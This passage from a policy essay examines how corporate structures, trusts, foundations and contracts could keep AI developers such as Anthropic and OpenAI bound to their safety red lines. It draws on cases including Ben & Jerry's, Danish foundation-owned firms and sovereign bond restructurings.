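Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director could cite those words to defend the company's decision to drop its pause promise or to oppose it, and either position would easily pass the legal test.

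A red line has to name a capability, a way of measuring it and a consequence. A purpose clause names none of these, so nobody can use it to decide whether a model that passes 60% of a bioweapons test is over the line. It can protect directors from some shareholder claims when they give up profit for safety. But this only permits them to hold a red line, which is much weaker than requiring them to.

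### Steward-ownership

Changing who holds the votes goes further than changing what the directors must consider. In steward-ownership, a foundation, a trust or the holder of a special share has enough control to block a sale that would take the company away from its purpose.

A company can protect its mission by giving an outside foundation a **veto share**. It first separates votes from profits by giving the people who run the business voting shares that pay no dividends, and giving investors dividend-paying shares without votes. The foundation then receives a share with perhaps 1% of the votes and a veto over a short list of changes, usually a sale of the company or any attempt to recombine votes and profits. Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave a share like this to the Purpose Foundation in 2018.

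The foundation has no say in how Ecosia runs its search engine, and its decisions are rarely hard, because it is usually obvious whether someone is trying to sell a company. It is much harder to tell whether a new biological threshold is looser than the old one. A foundation with a veto over red lines would need technical staff or a reviewer it trusted.

A **purpose trust** exists to pursue an aim. It has no beneficiaries, who in an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees misbehave, so its terms have to name someone else to enforce it. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the clothing company, gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and the non-voting shares to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. The family still helps to guide both, so nobody yet knows how the trust will operate without them.

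**Separated votes and dividends.** Bosch, the German engineering group, has separated votes from dividends in a similar way for decades. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the company but has no votes. A separate industrial trust has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have the rest. The foundation would benefit from higher dividends but can't vote for them.

**An industrial foundation with outside investors.** The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, but its shares carry about three quarters of the votes. Other investors can buy and sell the remaining shares without gaining control. Danish law also requires a public authority to approve any change to the foundation's purpose, so the board can't change it alone.

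A foundation can replace a company board that investors would otherwise control. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after disagreeing with the company's controlling foundation about how quickly to renew the board, and the foundation's own chair took over. The company was falling behind its competitors, and the foundation intervened to improve its performance rather than to restrain it.

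### Do foundation-owned companies last?

Most of the research on foundation-owned companies comes from Denmark, which has many of them, including Carlsberg. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that the foundation-owned ones performed no worse than the others. Economists might expect them to do badly, since nobody at the top gets rich from good management.

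In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) compared more than a hundred foundation-owned Danish companies. Companies did better when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's management, for example because different people sat on the foundation's board and the company's board. Hansmann and Thomsen think this distance makes the foundation's board behave more like an owner and less like a second set of managers.

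*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other Danish companies. Advocates of steward-ownership often cite a Danish estimate that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

That gap is probably much larger than the true effect of foundation ownership, because founders don't give foundations a random sample of companies. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, 160 are still alive after 30 years and 100 after 40, and ownership has no effect on survival. At year 30, the founders of 16 survivors give their companies to foundations. Ten of those 16 will reach year 40, a survival rate of 63%. Among the other 984 companies, 90 will reach it, or 9%. A simple comparison would make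 the foundation-owned companies look seven times as likely to survive, even though ownership had no effect.

Researchers can remove this error by comparing companies of the same age. Correcting for the founder's choice to give the company away is harder, because founders are more likely to do so when the company is healthy and free of debt than when it is failing. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that foundation control does not ruin companies than that it helps them survive.

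These studies also measure survival and profit, not whether a company keeps its founder's principles. A company that quietly abandoned those principles would still count as a success in all of them if it lasted a century and made good profits.

#### When the foundation needs the money

Fried and Reiter give another reason to be careful with the Danish evidence. They distinguish foundations whose goals fit investors' interests from those whose goals conflict with them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research out of the company's earnings, and the trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, uses its income to support a school. Both need their companies to make money, as do the other shareholders. Fried and Reiter think the same could be true of most of the Danish foundations.

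Bosch and Patagonia avoid the conflict by having no outside investors who want a financial return. Frontier AI developers can't easily do the same because they have to raise enormous sums to buy computing power. If a developer has both a red line and outside investors, its controlling body may have to stop something profitable that the investors have already paid for.

The line between the groups is not sharp, because even a trust that exists to collect dividends can end up opposing its fellow shareholders. In 2002 Hershey's trustees announced that they might sell the company. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, found that the news raised the share price by more than 25% after adjusting for market movements. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was worried about the local community, won a court order against the sale. The trustees gave up,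 and the shares fell by nearly 12%. But Hershey's investors were arguing about a price, whereas a safety red line could require an AI developer's investors to leave a finished product unsold for the good of humanity.

### Ben & Jerry's

The longest test of a mission that could conflict with profit is Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company known for its progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had fallen almost 50% from their peak. Unilever, a much larger consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual division of power, which Fried and Reiter describe in detail.

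The subsidiary's board had eleven members. Unilever chose two, one of them the chief executive. The other nine were independent directors who elected their own successors, and only a majority of the independent directors could ask to remove one of the nine. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled the finances, the operations and everything else that the agreement did not assign to the board.

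For about twenty years the two sides kept their arguments private. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept it open. They also considered suing Unilever more than once.

#### The licence and the override

An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories Israel has controlled since 1967. In July 2021 the board decided to end sales in the territories, over Unilever's objections. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence, which ran out at the end of 2022.

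The announcement also included a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added it against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. The promise appears to have been incompatible with the boycott, because under Israeli law a company selling in Israel couldn't refuse to sell in the territories.

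At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including a $111 million holding in New York. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew version of the brand. He had been about to lose his licence, but as an owner he could sell the ice cream there for as long as he liked.

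The board sued Unilever that July and settled in December. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. It could reject her choices only on reasonable grounds. It rejected her first choice of groups, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, alleging among other things that Unilever had blocked its public statements about Israel.

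#### The spin-off

In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served, which removed Mittal and two colleagues. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it. By late January 2026 only the two directors the parent company had chosen were left on the board. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would choose the other independent directors.

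The former directors challenged the new bylaws. On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major portions of the lawsuit (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Some claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*).

Funding has been another weak point. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been getting about $5 million a year from the company, lost that money in June 2025 after a dispute over an audit. A year later it warned that its operations were at risk, although Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the funding (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

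### Can guardians defeat their own mission?

Skeptics usually expect independent guardians to do too little to protect a mission, because founders, investors and staff with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Investors can't dismiss them, and no one can tie their pay to how well they serve humanity, since there is no agreed way to measure that. They may therefore start a dispute that is expensive for investors and get the opposite of what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's directors, for example, tried to end sales of its ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories, but their effort led to it being sold there indefinitely.

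Their other example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days. They conclude that investors should be wary of any company whose guardians they can't remove.

Fried and Reiter describe a real danger, but their evidence for it is thin. They found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and they acknowledge that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked tolerably for two decades. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

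Some of the harm they describe had other causes. They write that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the boycott, but Unilever had just released disappointing results, and the news report they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive did leave, but he had also just failed to buy a large business from the drug company GSK, and an activist investor had joined the board.

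A more serious reply is that the directors failed because they had too little power. They could object to how Unilever used the brand, but Unilever ran the company, employed the staff who published the statements, and transferred the Israeli business without the directors. If so, guardians need control over what they guard. An AI developer could do something similar by moving a model to an affiliate that its safety framework doesn't cover, so a guardian's veto should cover transfers as well as releases.

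Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, judged the same board more favorably. He or she found that its guaranteed seats were "surprisingly resilient" and protected the mission far better than Unilever's contractual promises did. That was a fair reading in spring 2025, but within a year a new owner had emptied those seats by changing the bylaws. Unless a court reverses the change, the seats will have protected the mission only until an owner was willing to attack them. A company that wants secure guardians should put their terms of office and the grounds for removing them in the charter, and require the guardians' consent to change either.

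The breadth of the mission mattered too. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the historical social mission, which covered subjects such as sustainable farming and fair trade and was supposed to be nonpartisan. If they are right, the directors strayed from the mission before they defeated it. Trustees who only had to decide whether a proposed change loosened a red line would have much less room to stray. They could still misjudge a change, but wrongly refusing one would leave the existing safeguard in place and would not commit the company to a new campaign.

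Investor losses are also a strange measure of failure for a red line, which is supposed to cost the company money when it matters. Fried and Reiter agree that AI could threaten humanity in a way that ice cream can't, and that guardians who hurt investors while advancing their mission might be working as intended. But they argue that guardians at one or two developers would achieve little, because rivals without guardians would take up whatever those developers gave up. As with competitor clauses, this argument is stronger for misuse by customers than for dangers from the developer's own model.

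They predict that few companies will choose fully protected guardians again, and that letting a supermajority of investors remove them, as Anthropic does, can reduce the risk. That power would probably have ended the Ben & Jerry's dispute in 2021. At an AI developer, it would also give the final decision on a red line to the people who lose the most money when the company keeps to it.

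## Who can undo the mission controls at Anthropic and OpenAI

When Fried and Reiter wrote, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could remove its guardians. Anthropic replaced its charter when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and its founders and employees now seem to hold most of the power to overrule the guardians. A foundation controls OpenAI on terms agreed with two state attorneys general. How secure a red line is at either company depends on who approves changes to the safety framework, who elects and removes those people, and who can rewrite the rules for electing them.

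### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic described its new structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on October 26. The board has seven seats, and the company has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four directors | None |
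| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

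If the founders agree, they win any general vote, and Anthropic can sell more Class A shares without reducing their 50.1%. The trust can't vote on general matters, but it has four seats that the founders don't vote on.

The founders' majority can lapse. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. After that, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover, and they could also slow anyone trying to replace directors for weakening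 a red line.

### The trust's fourth seat

The trust has four board seats to the founders' three, but it has less control over one of them. That seat belongs to a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust chooses someone for the seat, or removes the designated director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) also notes that one of the four seats needs additional approval.

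Suppose the founders want to drop a red line and the trustees want to keep it. Four directors have to vote for the change. The founders and the trustees can each fill three seats with people who agree with them, so the designated director has the deciding vote. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees may need the employees' support to replace the director.

One of the founders, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts "controlled" companies. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. That power therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can contest one of the trust's choices.

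An empty board seat could matter just as much. In October 2026 the board had one vacancy, which *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), identified as one of the trust's seats. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei's vote would have decided a three-three split over a red line unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees can remove this weakness by filling the seat.

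The trustees also choose one another, by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee. The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Because the trustees control these appointments, investors can't replace them, but a trustee who regularly disagrees with the others depends on them for another term.

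### Who can end the trust

Lichtenberg reports that the trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Anthropic has still planned for the possibility that the share will cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the filing quoted by Reuters. Without the share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those are too broad to fix a red line, as the last section explained.

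Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", but his summary gives no voting threshold. The rule on the designated director supports a narrower version of this claim. If the founders' three directors and the designated director vote together, and the employees back that director, the trust can't win a board vote.

The broader claim, that founders and employees could take away the trust's powers or dissolve it, is plausible. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the founders already carry general votes and that employees' Class E shares vote on specified protections. But the claim can't be relied on without confirming the voting threshold, which is the most important fact about the arrangement. Confirming it would require checking the charter's rule on its own amendment,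 any clause that cancels or converts the Class T share, and the trust agreement's rule on its own amendment.

Delaware's default rules give the trust some protection. The founders have the majority needed for most charter amendments, but they can't remove Class T's special powers unless the trust, its only holder, agrees. An override would need a way around this rule, perhaps a clause that cancels the share after a specified vote, or a power in the trust agreement to replace the trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, so the founders' 50.1% is probably not enough by itself.

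#### The old investor override

Investors played a much larger part before the listing. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier charter, quotes a rule that gave shareholders two ways to change the provisions on the trust. The first needed the agreement of a required share of the founders' voting stock, at least half of the Series A preferred stock, and at least 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock. The second needed 85% of all voting power, excluding the trust's share.

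Anthropic later amended that charter. By October 2026, loops could find no clause in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required supermajorities of several classes and the trust's own consent. The writer inferred that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have restricted the trust's choice of directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, also criticized this secrecy four days before the filing.

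If the old 85% rule applied to the general vote with the new shares, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach it. Outside investors could not reach it without the founders, even if they all agreed.

### From the trust to the safety policy

Anthropic's board must consult the trust on changes to the company's safety policy but doesn't need its approval. As Popular AI points out, Anthropic also states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can block decisions on a few matters, such as risk reports that rely heavily on what rivals are doing, but Bilanz's description of a trust that can block important decisions doesn't apply to changes to the safety policy.

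The trustees' main power is to choose directors, which is a slow way to protect a rule. If the board loosens a red line over their objections, the new text can take effect the same day. The trustees then have to agree on a response, recruit a director who understands the subject, and perhaps win an employee vote. A new majority could restore the old rule if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed it, but by then customers might have spent months using a model released under the looser rule.

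The power probably has more effect as a threat than when it is used. Directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to listen when the trustees object, if they believe the trustees would act.

Whether the trustees would act depends partly on who they are. The four trustees in late October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

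Frazier also told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The safety policy does not currently require that committee's consent before the board loosens any of the policy's terms, though it could.

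### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's chain of control is shorter. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the commercial company and can remove any of them, while investors elect none. The foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are more detached because they serve only on the foundation's board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026, though Christiano attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

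The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, so if keeping a red line cut the company's value by $100 billion, the foundation would have $26 billion less for its charitable work. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing from a similar fall in Anthropic's value, because its share carries no right to profits.

#### What the safety committee can do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to its foundation. In October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that set out the committee's authority. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

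This second power is valuable because it doesn't depend on the text of the Preparedness Framework, whereas most of the protections described so far disappear when someone deletes the rule that contains them. If OpenAI's chief executive deleted the cyber red line, the committee could still stop the next model that would have crossed it.

But the committee has to notice the problem and decide to act. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, can change the framework without the committee's approval. The committee can require changes to safety procedures, so it could probably order OpenAI to restore a deleted safeguard, but the looser rule would apply until it did. It also needs information from the company it supervises, and Aprill notes that companies like OpenAI don't have to make much public, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the committee works.

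#### A duty to consider only the mission

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security, instead of balancing it against investors' financial interests as they usually would. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

This bars a director from voting to loosen a red line on the grounds that a delay would upset shareholders before a share sale. The director may still argue that humanity will be worse off if a less careful rival takes the lead, or that the company cannot carry out its mission without revenue. Anthropic gave a reason much like the first when it dropped its promise to pause. A board can therefore make the decision that suits the business while citing only the mission, and it would be hard to prove that money was the real motive.

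#### Changing the terms

OpenAI can't on its own change the promises it made to the attorneys general, so they are harder to change than anything in its safety frameworks. The California terms are in a signed memorandum dated October 27, 2025. Delaware's attorney general announced the next day that she had ended her review.

Both sides can ordinarily change an agreement like the one with California by mutual consent. That would require OpenAI and one public official to agree, but not necessarily a court, a legislature or the people the mission is meant to protect. Both attorneys general are elected, so a successor may take a different view. An attorney general can also decide not to enforce an agreement, without changing its text.

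One expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general to have the October 2025 agreement modified. He thought this might happen if the company's structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price. A public official would at least have to agree, and would have political reasons to explain why. But OpenAI would be asking when it had the most money at stake and could warn both states about the consequences of refusing.

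| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The trust elects four; the founders normally decide the other three | The foundation elects all of them |
| Who can remove them | The trust can remove its four, though employees may have to vote on one; the general vote would normally decide for the rest | The foundation |
| Who chooses the guardians | The trustees | The foundation's directors |
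| Who can change the arrangement | Several parties together, probably including the founders and employees | OpenAI, with the consent of the attorneys general for whatever their terms cover |
| Who must approve a change to the safety framework | The board | The chief executive or a designate |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it clearly had the legal right to dismiss him. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

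Four days later, Altman was set to return. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

OpenAI's board could have kept its decision, since nobody overruled it through any formal procedure, but it would have been left in control of a company with hardly any staff. The employees had a strong bargaining position because another company was ready to hire them as a group, and many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Any guardian of an AI developer faces the same difficulty, because most of the company's value depends on employees who can resign.

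The episode is weaker evidence about red lines than about dismissals. An independent review found that the board dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, and the board gave the public very little explanation. Dismissing a popular chief executive also requires everyone else to work under a new one. Refusing to loosen a safeguard requires much less of them, since the company keeps its existing rule. Staff might still revolt if the refusal kept a finished flagship model off the market, but guardians with a specific rule and published reasons would have a better chance of keeping some of them on their side.

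OpenAI's present structure gives the foundation much the same kind of power the old board had. The October 2025 terms strengthen its legal position, and because the committee can stop a release, the foundation no longer has to dismiss anyone to enforce a red line. But neither prevents staff from leaving. Anthropic has partly formalized employees' power by letting them settle a dispute over the designated director in a vote instead of by threatening to resign. If most employees side with the founders, though, the trustees will lose whether the dispute is settled by a vote or by threats to resign.

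### Does an override keep guardians sensible?

Fried and Reiter worried that guardians could defeat their own mission, so they preferred Anthropic's old arrangement to OpenAI's because investors could end it. Guardians who know that a large majority of investors can overrule them have a reason to intervene selectively and explain their decisions. Investors may also be more willing to fund a company if they can end the arrangement.

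Critics of the trust, by contrast, concluded from the same power that the trust might be able to act only when stockholders didn't mind. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, points out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. On this view, stockholders wouldn't even need to hold a vote, because trustees who expected to lose would never object.

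A high threshold partly solves this problem. Under an 85% rule, shareholders with slightly more than 15% of the votes can protect the trustees. But support for an override depends mainly on how much money a refusal costs shareholders, and little on whether the refusal was right. If the trustees block one loosening worth 1% of the company's value and another worth 30%, few shareholders will campaign against the first refusal, but nearly all of them might campaign against the second. An override is therefore most likely to succeed when a red line is blocking something very profitable, even though red lines are meant to hold in exactly those cases.

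Founders and employees who hold an override know the models better than investors do, and many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But red lines interrupt their own plans, and they have money at stake. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which were worth about $21 billion at the closing price on November 20. Each has pledged to give away 80% of his or her equity, which would still leave more than $4 billion.

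As critics rightly say, a guardian offers little protection in a serious dispute if the people it is supposed to restrain can overrule it. But removing the override wouldn't be enough to make guardians strong. OpenAI's board had no formal override above it in 2023, and it still lost its dispute with Sam Altman within a week. A formal vote, with a notice period and published arguments, would at least have taken longer and required the board to explain its actions.

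A company could keep the check on reckless guardians and lose less of the protection if replacing them didn't immediately undo their decisions. For example, a supermajority could replace the trustees at any time, but any refusal they had already made would stay in force for another six months. Investors and staff could then remove trustees who had lost their judgment, but couldn't use that power to launch a blocked model the next week.

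## Putting the rule in a contract or a duty that outsiders can enforce

Founders, trustees and employees all belong to the company in some way, and together they can usually change its rules. Under a contract, an outsider also has to agree to the change, but this makes a red line harder to remove only if that outsider would refuse to release the company from it.

Suppose a developer promises a large bank, one of its customers, that it won't release any new model until an outside laboratory has checked it. A year later, skipping the check would earn the developer an extra $300 million, and the bank thinks a release without the check would cost the bank $10 million. If the developer pays the bank any amount between those two sums, both are better off, so they will probably agree to skip the check. They would probably do so even if the release imposed an expected loss of $1 billion on everyone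 else, because nobody else takes part in the negotiation.

*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) models a buyer and a seller who can't write down every situation in advance, so they renegotiate the contract once they know more. Each expects this and prepares less than would be best, because the other will get part of the gain. A developer that expects to buy its way out of a red line likewise has less reason to start building the safeguards early.

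*Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* (Jolls 1997) argues that two parties can both gain from being unable to change their contract later, and that courts should sometimes enforce an agreement not to change it. American courts have mostly refused to do so. Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic reason in 1919: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." Courts do often enforce a clause that requires changes to be in writing and signed by named people. Such a clause stops a sales manager from waiving a safeguard over the phone, but it can't stop the two companies from signing an amendment.

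A better way to limit changes is to give rights to a third party. If the developer and the bank intend their contract to benefit a safety nonprofit, the nonprofit can usually sue to enforce it. By default, they can still cancel the nonprofit's rights until it has relied on the promise, sued to enforce it or accepted it at either party's request. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, they can't if the promise itself rules out changes without the nonprofit's consent.

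The remedy matters as much as the right to sue. Courts normally compensate the holder of a broken promise only for its own loss, so the developer could skip the check and pay the bank $10 million. A nonprofit might have no financial loss. The contract can't set damages at $1 billion, because American courts refuse to enforce sums that look like a punishment. The contract should therefore entitle the holder to seek an injunction, a court order stopping the release. Judges give such clauses some weight but don't have to follow them.

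### What bondholders can vote away

With bonds, many outsiders can hold the same promise. A borrower in trouble may want all its lenders to accept less, and the bond's terms determine how many must agree.

| Type of bond | Who must agree to reduce a payment |
|---|---|
| US corporate bonds under Section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 | Each holder, for that holder's own bonds |
| Most foreign government bonds under New York law before 2003 | Each holder |
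| Early collective action clauses | Usually holders of 75% of that bond issue |
| 2014 model clause, one vote | Holders of 75% of all the affected issues together, if all get the same offer |
| 2014 model clause, two votes | Holders of two thirds of all the issues together, and of more than half of each one |

Section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act protects each bondholder's right to be paid on the due date and to sue for the money. As an exception, the bond's terms may allow holders of 75% of the debt to postpone interest for up to three years. A majority can change many other terms. Congress passed the Act after an official study found that insiders had used majority votes to force bad deals on small investors.

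Companies have found ways around the section. A company can offer to exchange old bonds for new ones, but only for holders who first vote to remove the old bonds' protections other than the right to payment. Investors who refuse keep that right but little else. A company can also file for bankruptcy, where creditors can accept a plan for their whole class if those in favor make up more than half of the voters and hold at least two thirds of the voters' claims by value.

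Education Management, an American college operator, went further. Under its 2014 restructuring plan, secured lenders would seize nearly all its assets and sell them to a new affiliate, leaving bondholders who refused the deal with a claim on a company that had almost nothing left. Marblegate, an investment fund that refused, sued and lost on appeal in 2017. The court held, two to one, that Section 316(b) protects the legal right to payment but not the practical chance of collecting it. A red-line contract should therefore also cover the developer's affiliates.

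Requiring unanimity also caused trouble for governments. Argentina defaulted in 2001, and by 2010 the holders of about 93% of the debt had accepted much less than they were owed. Some hedge funds held out and won a court order that stopped Argentina from paying the others unless it also paid the funds. This led to another default in 2014. In 2016 Argentina agreed to pay the four largest holdouts about $4.65 billion.

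Collective action clauses let a supermajority of bondholders accept new terms on behalf of all of them, and they became standard in bonds under New York law after Mexico used one in 2003. Greece showed how much the counting rule matters. In 2012 its parliament passed a law adding a clause to its Greek-law bonds, under which votes were counted across all of those bonds and the result bound every holder. It couldn't do this to its English-law bonds, where investors voted issue by issue and blocked the change in about half of the issues. Greece paid those holdouts, who held roughly €6.4 billion, in full. In 2020, newer clauses let Argentina restructure 99% of some $65 billion in bonds after about 93.5% of holders accepted.

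If changing a red line requires unanimous consent, a single holder can keep it in place. But Argentina's holdouts wanted money and stopped objecting once they were paid. Suppose twenty customers hold a developer's promise, each would lose $5 million if the developer dropped it, and dropping it is worth $500 million to the developer. Under unanimity, each customer can demand a large share of that gain, and the talks may collapse for reasons unrelated to safety. Under a 75% rule, the developer needs only fifteen customers and could buy their consent for little more than $75 million. Requiring the same offer to all twenty raises the total only to about $100 million. No voting threshold can reliably protect the red line if every holder is willing to sell.

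Under bond law, bonds that the borrower controls don't count in the bondholders' vote. This safeguard is easy to copy. A developer's investors and affiliates should likewise have no vote on releasing the developer from its commitment. This would matter at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google are shareholders as well as business partners.

### Who could hold the promise

| Holder | What it might want for a waiver | Main weakness |
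|---|---|---|
| Customer | A discount or early access to the new model | Often wants the release too |
| Insurer | A higher premium, or an exclusion for the new risk | Can protect itself without protecting the public |
| Lender | A fee or a higher interest rate | Cares mainly about repayment |
| Government | Access for its own agencies, or political support | Priorities change with elections |
| Rival developer | The same freedom for itself | Antitrust law may forbid the agreement |
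| Nonprofit | Grants, model access or influence | Needs money and technical staff |

Lenders already hold similar promises about the climate. Enel, an Italian power company, sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed an emissions target, and it missed its target for 2023. The higher rate gave Enel a reason to cut emissions, but it also meant its lenders earned more when it missed the target, so a red-line bond should send the extra interest to someone who has no say over waivers.

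Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down by itself, apart from accepting embedded evaluators. A developer in that position could make a contract with a rival, but the two could release each other if both wanted to loosen their red lines. A contract between competitors to delay products could also break American antitrust law unless the government approved it.

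The best candidate to enforce the rule is a nonprofit whose charter bars it from taking money from the developer or its investors. The nonprofit's staff may still want access to the developer or good relations with it, as with METR. A private deal between the two would be harder to make if a second enforcer with different interests, such as an insurer, also had to agree.

No developer appears to have published a contract that lets a private outsider block a release under a red line. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general comes closest, but its promises are made to a public official. Unpublished contracts may contain such promises, but these would do little to reassure the public.

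OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows what could happen to a red line written into a contract. Partly to protect OpenAI's mission, the agreement originally cut off Microsoft's access to new technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had built artificial general intelligence. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify the declaration, and that Microsoft's rights would cover later models until 2032. They could rewrite the clause without anyone else's consent because they were the only parties to the contract.

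The other contract was between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the department demanded that it allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. The terms restricted the customer, and Anthropic could have waived them at any time. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) argues that when limits are set this way, they are "optional, negotiable, and subject to competitive pressure". The dispute shows that a government can also press a developer, as its customer, to loosen them.

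### False statements and announced changes

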